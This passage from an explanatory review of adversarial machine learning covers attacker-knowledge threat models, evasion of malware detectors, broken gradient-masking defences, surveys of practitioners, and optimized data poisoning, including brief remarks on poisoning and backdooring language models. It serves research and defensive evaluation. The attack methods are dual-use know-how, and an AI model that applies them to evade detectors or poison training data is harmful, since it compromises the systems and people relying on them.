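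This attacker still knew every feature and the learning algorithm, and the 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training data. Keeping the weights and the training data secret therefore gave this detector little protection, but the experiment did not test an attacker who had to guess the features. The attack also changed keyword counts rather than the files themselves. The researchers argued, but did not test, that an attacker could easily turn the new counts back into a working file.

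### The case for assuming the worst

One argument for testing against perfect knowledge is that secrets leak, which is also the usual argument against security by obscurity. In the 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues warn that relying on unjustified secrets can lead to unforeseen, catastrophic vulnerabilities. They allow secrets, but want the designer to justify each one.

The other argument is that the best-informed attacker sets a limit on the damage. It follows from the way the scheme separates knowledge from capability. Let Φ again be the set of attacks that the attacker's capability allows, and L(a) the real damage that attack a does. An attacker with perfect knowledge can calculate L and picks a*, the attack in Φ with the highest value. An attacker with limited knowledge has only an estimate of L, and picks the attack â for which the estimate is highest. Both choose from the same set,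 so whatever the estimate is,

L(â) ≤ L(a*)

An attacker who knows less may make a worse choice than a*, but never a better one. The designer can therefore run one test instead of guessing what each possible attacker knows. The chapter on support vector machines calls the perfect-knowledge setting potentially too pessimistic, but recommends it as a lower bound on the classifier's performance under attack.

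Demontis and colleagues applied the argument to Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin gives each app a list of features that are 1 or 0, such as whether the app asks for permission to send text messages, and classifies the list with a linear support vector machine. The study describes five attackers in order of increasing knowledge:

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | How the attacker changes the malware |
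|---|---|---|
| Zero effort | Nothing | Not at all |
| Obfuscation | Nothing | Runs a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code |
| Mimicry | The features, and similar data | Makes the app's features resemble those of harmless apps |
| Limited knowledge | Also the learning algorithm | Attacks a surrogate |
| Perfect knowledge | The training data, the features and the trained classifier | Attacks Drebin's actual weights |

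Demontis and colleagues think a real attacker is unlikely to learn the trained weights. They include an attacker who knows them because the result is an upper bound on the loss of performance, against which they can compare the other four attackers.

They also used the worst case as a design tool. If an attacker changes K features of a linear classifier, the score can fall by at most K times the largest weight (ignoring signs), no matter what the attacker knows. They therefore modified the training of the support vector machine to cap the size of every weight. In the earlier spam example, disguising the word "viagra" lowered the score by 5 points. If no weight exceeded 0.5, the same drop would take at least ten changes. The drawback is that the classifier has to rely on many features, some of them redundant, instead of a few informative ones. The researchers chose the caps that maximized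 the sum of accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy under simulated perfect-knowledge attacks, with a factor for how much security should count. They report that the new detector resisted evasion better and lost only a little accuracy on unmodified apps.

### When the simulated attack is not the worst

The bound holds only if the simulated attacker finds a*. The simulated spammer in the 2014 paper did, but gradient search is not guaranteed to find it for most other classifiers.

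In the PDF study, for example, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than support vector machines, even with perfect knowledge, because of the shape of their score. The network calculates an internal value h and outputs 1/(1 + e^(−h)), which lies between 0 and 1. At the midpoint, h = 0, the slope of this curve is 0.25. At h = 10, where the network is nearly certain that a file is malicious, the slope is about 0.000045, roughly 5,500 times smaller. A step there hardly lowers the output, so the search stopped after a few steps for most of the malicious files.

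Biggio and colleagues had a remedy, which they had introduced for a related problem. A search can wander into regions that contain no training samples, where the score means little and a surrogate's estimate is least reliable. They therefore added a second term to the quantity the attacker minimizes, which rewards similarity to known legitimate samples:

minimize ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ, k is a similarity that declines with distance, h now stands for the distance over which it declines, and λ sets the term's weight. This mimicry term gave the search a direction to follow even where the network's output was flat, and both attackers evaded the neural networks much more successfully. Against the linear support vector machine, the term weakened the attack because the search took a less direct route and needed more changes.

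The attacker's knowledge and the networks were the same in both tests, but the apparent worst case was very different. A designer who had run only the plain gradient search could have chosen a neural network for its security. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe the general problem in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*: scores from an approximate search are bounds "in the wrong direction". The search gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, but the designer wants an upper bound. Finding the exact worst case for a neural network is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network.

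### Testing against attackers who know the defence

Many published defences for image classifiers seemed to withstand attackers with full access to the model until later researchers broke them with better attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were claimed to resist such attackers but had no mathematical proof of robustness. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker, an effect that Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients.

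Some of the seven defenses process the image with a step that has no usable gradient. Others change each image at random, so a gradient calculated once is wrong the next time. Others pass the image through so many stages that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. In all these cases, images that fool the classifier still exist, but the usual way of finding them fails. Athalye and colleagues found substitutes for the missing gradients, such as an average over the random changes or a smooth approximation of the step that had no gradient.

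They changed images only within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven defences, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last, which they count as only partly broken. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, which trains the model to classify attacked images correctly. One of them still classified 47% of attacked images correctly, as its designers had claimed.

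Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an evaluation has failed, several of which follow from the bound, because a weaker attack should never beat a stronger one. If a single-step attack does better than one that takes many steps, the longer search has got stuck. Gradient search has also got stuck if random guessing finds errors it misses, or if an attacker without the model does better than one who has it, as sometimes happens with surrogate attacks. The success rate should also rise as the limit on changes is relaxed, and should reach 100% when there is no limit. Gilmer and colleagues call a result that breaks this order "hardness inversion" and treat it as evidence of an incomplete evaluation. By their count, three papers, including the one by Athalye and colleagues, had already shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported.

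This work led to the rule that a designer must test a defence against an adaptive attacker, one who knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. Running a standard attack with full access to the weights is not enough. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) observe that attackers who knew the defence had consistently defeated defences with high benchmark scores, and cite work by Tramèr and colleagues from the same year among the examples. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. No finite series of tests can show this, but a mathematical proof can for the changes to the input that it covers. Athalye and colleagues left two defences with such proofs out of their study.

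The rule still applied in 2025 and 2026, and defences still failed to meet it. One popular family of defences passes each image through a generative model before classifying it, which is meant to remove whatever an attacker has added. An attacker who also calculates gradients through the generative model can make it produce an image that the classifier gets wrong.

### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues questioned who would use these attacks, though they did not dispute that the attacks work. In the more than fifty defence papers they surveyed, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only slightly, often so slightly that people will not notice. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to accept such a limit and found no compelling example. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers don't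 mind, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues exempted some older work on spam, malware and network intrusions from this criticism because it had described its attackers realistically.

They illustrated the point with the best available defence for handwritten digits, a model by Madry and colleagues that nobody had broken within the usual limit on changes. They drew a line at a random angle across each image, which left the digit easy to read. The attack used no knowledge of the weights, architecture or training data, and it typically fooled the model within six queries. The inequality L(â) ≤ L(a*) still holds, because it compares attackers with the same capability. An attacker with no knowledge can do more damage than one with perfect knowledge if the first is allowed to change more of the image. The perfect fake fingerprint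 in the 2014 biometric experiment was dangerous for the same reason.

Gilmer and colleagues also question the assumption that attackers have perfect knowledge. A social media site may ban a user after the first forbidden upload, which leaves an attacker few chances to learn about the filter. They quote a warning by Huang and colleagues that a threat model may be too pessimistic if it gives the attacker an unrealistic amount of information.

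At a research seminar in Germany in July 2022, some participants from industry repeatedly objected that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, then looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. They found no incident that involved gradients or inputs of the kind researchers study.

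They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the company's detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that attackers had known for decades.

This evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Victims may not notice that an attacker has evaded a classifier, and may not report it if they do. The phishing sample also contained only pages on which the detector was uncertain, whereas the attacker of 2013 looks for the lowest possible score. A successful attack of that kind would leave the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute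 gradients.

Their argument about cost does not depend on that question. An attacker uses the cheapest method that works, and a classifier is usually only one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries, and few messages reach the deep learning model in the last layer. The result depends on several layers and arrives with a delay, so an attacker cannot easily tell what the model decided.

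Researchers rarely report how much money or human work an attack takes. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning. Only three of these stated a cost in money, and none included the cost of human work. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

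Evtimov and colleagues reach a similar view after testing, with full access, machine learning systems that had millions of users. Attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all the model's parameters. Many of the weaknesses were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. The team concludes that unsophisticated attacks are currently more likely than sophisticated ones and just as hard to stop.

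*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also uses this objection to argue against resource-intensive defences and in favour of its own lightweight one. It argues that outsiders can neither inspect nor query network intrusion detectors, and that the detectors' features constrain one another so tightly that many gradient-based changes to them are impossible. This description is plausible, but it assumes that the model and its data stay secret.

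### What practitioners report about access

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners who build such systems about the threats they faced. Some had experienced evasion or poisoning, but as a group they worried more about ordinary security problems such as access control and stolen resources. When they considered an attack irrelevant, it was often because the way they used the model made the attack infeasible.

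The larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), measured how much access outsiders have. It collected answers from 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. About half worked in organizations with models already in use, and three quarters of the employers had their headquarters in Europe or North America. In the most common arrangement (32.8%), outsiders could send inputs to the model and see its outputs but had neither the model nor the training data. In another 25.1% of cases, outsiders had no access at all.

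Only 11 people, or 4.1% of the sample, worked on a model that outsiders could both inspect and send inputs to, as evasion with perfect knowledge requires. If the attacker does not need access to the model itself, the figure rises to 34.6%. Practitioners also tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. No queries were allowed by 36.5%, fewer than 100 by 15.6%, and unlimited queries by 15.5%, while only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Eight of 11 published attacks that work through queries alone needed between 100 and 1,000 queries.

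For poisoning, the survey compared the amount of training data that attackers alter in published papers with the amount that practitioners take from public sources, where an outsider might be able to alter it:

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that alter this share | Backdoor papers that alter this share | Practitioners who take this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 3 | 0 | At most 30.3% |
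| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | At most 10.7% |
| Less than 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% |

The two upper figures in the last column are estimates, because the survey's answer categories did not match the papers' categories, and about a fifth of the participants did not answer. Most papers assumed a poison rate between 10% and 30%, which was the least common range in practice. The mismatch is probably greater than the table shows, since an attacker is unlikely to control all the public data a company uses. Later experiments on large language models also found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

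Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, but also that every type of attack they examined was possible against some of the systems. Their figures cover only the access that companies allow and leave out what an intruder could steal. Outsiders may also have more opportunities than these figures indicate. Of the participants who said that outsiders could not reach their training data, at least 42% took some of those data from public sources. Almost half of all participants fine-tuned a model made by someone else, that is, trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and start with a good surrogate.

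### A yardstick, not a forecast

Defenders of the convention can accept most of these findings, because they use the perfect-knowledge result as a fixed point of comparison, as Demontis and colleagues did with their five attackers, and not as a prediction of what attackers will know. The gap between the curves for perfect and limited knowledge shows how much protection secrecy provides. In the PDF experiment the gap was small, so a real attacker's lack of access to the weights would have given little protection. Where the gap is large, the designer knows which secrets to protect and what would happen if they leaked.

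*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers another reply. An attacker who does not compute gradients can try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. The paper treats this as essentially the same search as the gradient attack, except that the changes are chosen at random instead of by the gradient. If so, knowledge mainly saves the attacker effort. But the attacker still needs some way to tell which change worked best. More than a third of the practitioners in the 2023 survey allowed no queries, and an attacker on such a system would need a surrogate.

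These replies deal with the attacker's knowledge but not with capability. A curve for an attacker who may change only a few pixels tells a designer little about one who will crop the picture. Nor does a yardstick tell a designer how much to spend on the worst case. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a calculation that does. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers, a classifier's expected error is

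(1 − p) × (error on ordinary inputs) + p × (error under attack)

A defence that makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs is worth having only if attacks are frequent enough. For one defended image classifier, the break-even attack rate was 7.1%, so a designer who expected a lower rate should have preferred the undefended model. This figure assumes that every attacker uses the strong attack from the test. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence which stops only poorly informed attackers can be worth building, because such attackers are more common.

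NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, includes both points of view and sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge into white-box, black-box and gray-box. White-box attackers know the whole system, including any defences, so this category covers adaptive attacks. NIST gives the same reason for studying white-box attacks as the Cagliari group, which is to test systems and defences against the worst case. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about the system, though they may be able to query it, and NIST considers their attacks the most practical. Everything in between is gray-box. These labels are convenient but less detailed than the five knowledge items of 2014. An attacker with only the training data and one with only the algorithm are both gray-box. The "perfect knowledge" attacker of the 2013 experiments is also gray-box, because it has the model and its parameters but not the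 training data.

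## Poisoning as an optimization problem: what the attacker had to know

A poisoner, unlike an evader, has to predict how the attack will affect the victim's training. In the 2010s researchers wrote this as one optimization problem nested inside another. At first they could solve it only for simple learners, and mostly for attackers who knew nearly everything about the victim.

### The two-level problem

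Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, give the general form. With D_p for the poisoned samples, it is

maximize L_val(D_val, ŵ) over D_p in Φ

subject to ŵ ∈ argmin over w of L_train(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

The second line is the victim's ordinary training, which produces the parameters ŵ from the clean training data D_tr and the poison. In the first line, the attacker chooses whichever poison allowed by their capability Φ maximizes the trained model's loss on D_val, a clean validation set that stands in for the data the model will be used on. An attacker who wants particular errors relabels the validation set with the desired wrong answers and minimizes the loss instead.

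The poison does not appear in the first line at all, because it affects the model's errors only through ŵ. Take a learner that estimates one number by averaging its training data. It has nine honest data points that average 0, which is also the right answer, and the attacker adds a tenth point, x. Training gives ŵ = x/10, so the squared error is x²/100, and the attacker moves x as far from 0 as Φ allows. In general, the attacker follows the slope

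(change in ŵ per change in x) × (change in validation loss per change in ŵ)

The first factor is 0.1 in the example, but it is usually hard to calculate. An evader does not need to calculate this factor, because the model stays the same while the input changes.

Some learners, including support vector machines and logistic regression, have a convex, or bowl-shaped, training loss. Training ends at the bottom, where the slope is zero, and the slope must still be zero after the poison moves a little and the model retrains. This condition gives a system of equations for the missing factor. Solving it directly for a model with p parameters requires a matrix with p² entries and time that grows with p³. For a network with 450,000 parameters, which is small by current standards, the matrix alone would take up about 800 gigabytes. Neural network training also usually stops before the slope reaches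 exactly zero, so the condition does not hold.

Each part of the problem calls for different knowledge:

| Part of the problem | What the attacker needs | Item in the 2014 list |
|---|---|---|
| D_tr | The training data | k.i |
| The form of each poisoned sample | The features | k.ii |
| L_train and its minimization | The learning algorithm | k.iii |
| ŵ | Nothing more, since the attacker can run the training | k.iv, derived from the others |
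| D_val | Clean data like those the model will meet | Not listed |

The parameters of the model currently in use do not appear in the problem, because the poisoned model will have different ones. Feedback does not appear either. An attacker can derive ŵ exactly only if training on the same data always produces the same parameters. A neural network usually starts from random parameters and processes its data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Even an attacker with all the data and code can then predict the victim's model only roughly.

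### One poisoned image against a support vector machine

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, solved the problem for one poisoned sample at a time. Their attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data. They called knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but argued that a real attacker could use a surrogate set from the same source, and that their results would show the worst case.

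The attack starts with a mislabelled copy of an ordinary sample and changes it in small steps that raise the validation loss, updating the trained machine after each step. Only some training samples, the support vectors, determine the machine's decisions. The formula for how the machine responds to the poison is valid only while the same samples remain support vectors, so the steps have to be small.

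The researchers tested the attack on MNIST images of handwritten digits, using classifiers that distinguished 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each classifier learned from 100 images, and the attacker had 500 more for validation. In the published example runs, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The same image did less damage when it was mislabelled but not yet optimized.

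One image has far more influence in a training set of 100 than in a set of one million, and the results varied widely between runs. As with evasion, the gradient search may also miss the worst case, because the validation loss has many local peaks. The search ended at a good peak in a test with only two features, where the researchers could map the loss across the whole feature space, but this mapping is not feasible for images with 784 pixels.

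The attacker also chooses the label of the poisoned sample. Biggio and colleagues call this an important practical limitation, because a spammer can send any message but cannot make the recipient mark it as legitimate. Another open problem was how to turn optimized features back into a real email or program. Both problems concern the attacker's capability, so the attack made generous assumptions about capability as well as knowledge. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues restated the attack within their scheme and identified its natural targets as systems that retrain on data collected in operation, especially without human labelling.

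### Replacing the training data

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, tested how much an attacker loses by not having the training data. They attacked feature selection, the step in which a developer chooses the features a classifier will use. They studied LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, which all learn a weight for each feature and penalize large weights. LASSO's penalty makes many weights exactly zero, ridge regression spreads weight over more features, and the elastic net combines the two penalties.

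The task was again to detect malicious PDF files from keyword counts, with 114 keywords as features. The victim trained on 300 files. The attacker with perfect knowledge had the same files, while the attacker with limited knowledge had 300 others from the same sources. Both attackers knew the features and the selection method. The researchers averaged the results over five random splits of the data, with 5,000 test files in each.

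At a poison rate of 20%, or 75 samples added to the 300, LASSO's classification error rose from 2% to 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. The results did not differ substantially between the two attackers.

The selected features changed much sooner. The researchers compared the features chosen before and after poisoning with a stability index:

I = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

Here d is the number of features, k is the number in each selection, and r is the number the two selections share. The index is 1 if the selections are identical and about 0 if they overlap only as much as expected by chance. When each selection contains 30 of 114 keywords, about eight are expected to overlap by chance. A poison rate below 5% (about 15 samples) brought LASSO's index close to zero. Ridge regression was more stable, and the researchers suggest that its more even weights reduce the influence of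 each training sample.

Keeping the training data secret therefore gave these methods almost no protection. The attacker's substitute data were as numerous as the victim's and came from the same place, which makes this result less surprising. An attacker with only 30 files, or with files from another country, might have done worse.

### Surrogate data and surrogate learners

Muñoz-González and colleagues divided limited knowledge into two cases. An attacker with surrogate data lacks the victim's training data, as in Xiao's experiment. An attacker with a surrogate learner has the real training data, perhaps because they are public, but attacks a different algorithm from the victim's. This case also includes attackers who know the victim's algorithm but cannot, for computational reasons, solve the two-level problem for it, a limit that would not appear in a list of what they know.

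The researchers also found a way to attack neural networks directly. They replaced the exact minimum in the second line of the problem with a fixed number of training steps, between 60 and 200 in most of their experiments. To calculate the effect of the poison, they went through those steps in reverse, reconstructing each earlier set of parameters from the next one to avoid storing them all.

The experiments covered attackers with perfect knowledge and attackers with a surrogate learner, but not attackers with surrogate data. One task was spam filtering with 54 word features, 100 training emails and up to 20 poisoned ones. At a poison rate of 15%, an attacker with perfect knowledge raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network with ten hidden units to as much as 25%. On a second task, detecting ransomware, the network was about as vulnerable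 as the linear classifiers.

The attacker lost little by not knowing the algorithm when both the surrogate and the victim were linear. Poison made for a linear classifier did less damage to the network, and poison made for the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. So how much protection a secret algorithm offers depends on how much it differs from the attacker's guess. How well poison works on models it wasn't made for later became a separate research question.

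With ten digits to recognize and 1,000 training images, a poison rate below 6% almost doubled the error of logistic regression. When the attacker wanted 8s to be mistaken for 3s, a rate below 4% raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50% and did not affect most other digits.

The attack had much less effect on a larger network. This was a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with more than 450,000 parameters. Its error hardly changed when the team added ten poisoned images to its 1,000 training images. Under the same conditions, the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) dismisses the 2017 attack on neural networks as ineffective because accuracy fell by less than 1%. That figure fits the convolutional network but not the small one, whose error on spam rose substantially. The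 convolutional test was a brief demonstration with a poison rate of about 1%, so it was too limited to show whether large networks resist poisoning in general.

### FAIL: grading partial knowledge

By 2018 attackers called "black-box" in one paper might know all the features, while in another they had only raw files. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed four dimensions on which to grade every attacker:

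- Features: which features the attacker knows
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm and its parameters
- Instances: which labelled training samples the attacker has
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change

These dimensions largely regroup items from the 2014 scheme, and leverage corresponds to item c.iv of capability. What was new was that Suciu and colleagues varied each dimension by degrees and measured the result. They used StingRay, their own targeted poisoning attack, which is designed to make a classifier misjudge one chosen input while its overall performance stays almost the same. Unlike the 2012 attacker, the StingRay attacker does not control the labels.

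They ran 1,717 attacks on the Android malware detector Drebin, each meant to get one malicious app accepted. For every attack they recorded whether it worked on the attacker's surrogate and whether it then worked on the real detector:

| What the attacker lacks | Success on the surrogate | Success on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| 80% of the features | 79% | 3% |
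| The training algorithm (another linear method instead) | 42% | 33% |
| 90% of the training data | 69% | 27% |
| All the training data (43,865 similar apps instead) | 36% | 29% |
| The ability to change about 60% of the features | 32% | 32% |

Keeping features secret protected this detector best. The earlier studies could not have found this, because their limited-knowledge attackers knew every feature. An attacker who lacked features was also badly misled, since more than three quarters of the attacks seemed to work on the surrogate. Attacks also succeeded less often when the attacker had little influence over the features. Against a system that predicts which organizations will suffer data breaches, the success rate was 63% with broad influence and 5% with little.

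Attackers who knew more did not always do better against an image classifier. An attacker with 35,000 of the 50,000 training images could have succeeded on 76 of 100 targets, and one with all of them on 74, but a difference of two could easily be chance. Restricting which pixels the attacker could change made a larger difference. Of the attacks that the attacker would have launched, 78 succeeded with the restriction and 70 without it. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for cases like this, where a more limited attacker does better, so StingRay's white-box result is not an upper bound on the damage.

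### Assumptions hidden in the defences

Suciu and colleagues used the four dimensions to check which assumptions earlier papers had left unstated. They asked whether each attack paper specified and tested the attacker's limits on each dimension, and whether each defence worked by keeping something secret or by making attacks harder.

One of these defences was RONI ("reject on negative impact"), the Berkeley group's method of discarding training messages that reduce accuracy. According to Suciu and colleagues, RONI relies on the secrecy of the training data, and its designers had not tested it against attackers who were well informed in other respects. It also assumes that each poisoned sample does noticeable harm by itself. StingRay violates that assumption by using many samples that each have little effect.

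In the test on Drebin, RONI undid none of the attacks. A version that was told which app the detector had misclassified undid 15%. Another defence, which compares classifiers trained on data from different periods, rejected the entire training set. On the breach predictor, it corrected 55% of the errors, but the predictor's performance fell to 91% of its original level.

These defences had looked stronger because their designers had tested them against poison that stood out. The new comparison on Drebin covers only 97 successful attacks because RONI was so slow. The attacker also had full knowledge, so the comparison does not show that a poorly informed attacker would evade the defences. In a smaller test, a less informed attacker had only a sample of the training data, and RONI still missed most of the low-impact poison.

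The classification also contains the kind of mistakes it was meant to prevent. It marks knowledge of the training data as irrelevant to the 2012 attack, although that attack explicitly assumes that knowledge. It lists the 2017 study as testing partial knowledge of the training data, but the attacker had all the training data in every experiment.

### Neural networks and metagradients

Poisoning a large network so that its overall accuracy falls remained difficult. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) introduced a faster attack that generates thousands of poisoned samples in one pass, but the damage was still small relative to the poison rate. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) avoided the nested problem. Its attack, Gradient Canceling, first picks parameters that perform badly, then looks for poison that satisfies

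(1 − λ) · g(clean data) + λ · g(poison) ≈ 0

where g is the average training gradient at those parameters and λ is the poison rate. If the two gradients cancel, training has no reason to move away from the bad parameters. Nothing guarantees that it will arrive there in the first place.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, returned to the two-level problem and computed its gradient through the entire training process. This metagradient measures how a small change to the training data would alter the finished model's loss. The obvious method stores the model's state after every training step. Their algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few states and reruns parts of the training to recover the others. For T steps and a user-chosen number k, it keeps on the order of k·log_k(T) states and runs the training 1 + log_k(T) times. With 4,096 steps and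 k = 8, that means about 32 stored states and five training runs.

The attacker had the training set and the learning algorithm but not the test set. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the 40,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with any valid images and labels, a poison rate of 2.5%. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. A network with a single layer reaches 83% on clean data, so the poison more than cancelled the benefit of a deep network. Under the same rules, the Gradient Canceling attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The larger drop reported earlier for that attack came from tests that allowed pixel values no real image can have.

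Engstrom and colleagues tested the poison on models trained from new random parameters with the data in a new order, so the attacker does not need to know the victim's random choices. The attack does depend on the training method. Under standard training, a tiny change to the data could alter the final model abruptly, which often made metagradients infinite or useless. The researchers therefore modified the network and its training so that the model responded more smoothly to changes in the data. A real attacker cannot make the victim do the same, so they also tested the finished poison in a standard training run, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The poison kept most of its effect in this test, which in the 2017 terminology is an attack with a surrogate learner.

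So the neural networks in the earlier studies resisted poisoning at least partly because the attacks were weak. The 2025 result is not the exact worst case either, because the set of images the attacker could replace was fixed in advance and gradient steps can end at a local maximum. Even for logistic regression, a much simpler model, *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) notes that an earlier attack had not been proven optimal.

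### The cost for a large language model

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large collection of text. Few organizations can afford even one pretraining run of a leading model. If pretraining takes a million steps and the attacker uses REPLAY with k = 10, one metagradient requires seven training runs, and the attacker needs a new metagradient each time they adjust the poison. The backward calculation adds to this, since it takes two to three times the work of an ordinary one and cannot yet use the specialized software that makes training fast.

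Engstrom and colleagues did apply metagradients to a model with two billion parameters, but to select data for fine-tuning, which is far shorter than pretraining. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also uses metagradients to select data, but calculates them over segments of the training instead of the whole run. Metagradients also still require smooth training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which uses them to trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples, finds that their validity depends on the training recipe. A language model's developer chooses that recipe without regard to the attacker's needs.

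Text adds another difficulty because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by small amounts, so the attacker can use the gradient only to choose which replacements to try. The calculation also requires the full training corpus and the training code, which leading developers do not publish.

Research on the exact two-level problem has therefore been limited to small tasks. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) solves it for a regression model with 100 training points, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) tests its poisoning method on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

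For language models, researchers approximate the victim's training run. *Winter Soldier* (2025) uses a trained surrogate model to search for text whose training gradient resembles that of a secret target sequence, so that learning from the text should push a new model towards the target. This replaces the victim's entire training run with one gradient from the surrogate. Many backdoor attacks on language models need no optimization, because the attacker pairs a trigger with the behaviour they want the model to learn.

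## Whether poison made for one model works on another

An attacker who cannot run the victim's training has to prepare the poison on a surrogate model and hope that it also harms the real one. In experiments by Muñoz-González and colleagues, the poison lost little of its effect when both models were linear and much more when one of them was a neural network. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues studied which properties of the two models explain such differences.

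Their attacker knows the features but not the training data, the type of classifier or the trained parameters, and cannot query the target. Suciu and colleagues had studied a broader kind of transfer, in which the attacker may also lack some of the features. If the attacker knows the features, the surrogate and the target accept the same inputs, so researchers can directly compare how the same change affects the two models.

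### Transferability and its upper bound

The definition is easiest to follow for evasion. The attacker starts with an input x whose correct label is y, looks for the change δ̂ that most increases the surrogate's loss, and gives the changed input to the target. Transferability is the target's loss on that input:

T = ℓ(y, x + δ̂, w)

Here w stands for the target's parameters. The higher the loss, the better the attack has transferred. For small changes, the loss rises roughly in a straight line, so

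T ≈ ℓ(y, x, w) + δ̂·g

where g is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input. The product δ̂·g multiplies the change in each feature by its slope and adds up the results. The first term is the loss without an attack, so δ̂·g is the damage.

An attacker with perfect knowledge can calculate g, while an attacker with a surrogate has only the surrogate's gradient, ĝ. If the change may have a length of at most ε, the best use of ĝ is to go the whole distance in its direction. The target's loss then increases by

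Δℓ = ε(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ ≤ ε‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The right-hand side is the increase that an attacker with perfect knowledge achieves by moving along g itself. The two sides are equal only if both gradients point in the same direction.

For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues replace the loss on one input with the loss on the validation set after the target has trained on the poisoned data. The gradient then measures how that loss changes as the attacker alters a poisoned sample, so calculating it requires solving the two-level problem. The inequality keeps the same form.

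The earlier inequality L(â) ≤ L(a*) showed only that an attacker who knows less cannot make a better choice. This one also estimates how much the missing knowledge weakens the attack. But it relies on the straight-line approximation, which works best for small changes and smooth models, and poisoners often change their samples a lot.

### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues derived three measures from this analysis. One is the size of the target's gradients, S = ‖g‖, which limits the damage any attacker can do with any surrogate. It depends on the model's complexity, or how closely it can fit its training data. A developer reduces complexity by strengthening regularization, the penalty on complicated rules (the λ in the training formula). A strongly regularized model is smoother and has smaller gradients. The steadier intrusion detector in the 2014 experiment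 fits this pattern, since its small γ also made its decision function smoother.

The alignment of the two gradients is the cosine of the angle between them:

R = (ĝ·g) / (‖ĝ‖‖g‖)

This is also the surrogate attack's damage divided by the perfect-knowledge attack's damage. Suppose there are only two features, the target's gradient is (4, 3), which has a length of 5, and ε is 0.1. An attacker with perfect knowledge raises the loss by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Other surrogates give these results:

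| Surrogate's gradient | Cosine | Change to the input | Increase in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1 | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.50 |
| (3, 4) | 0.96 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.48 |
| (0, 5) | 0.60 | (0, 0.10) | 0.30 |
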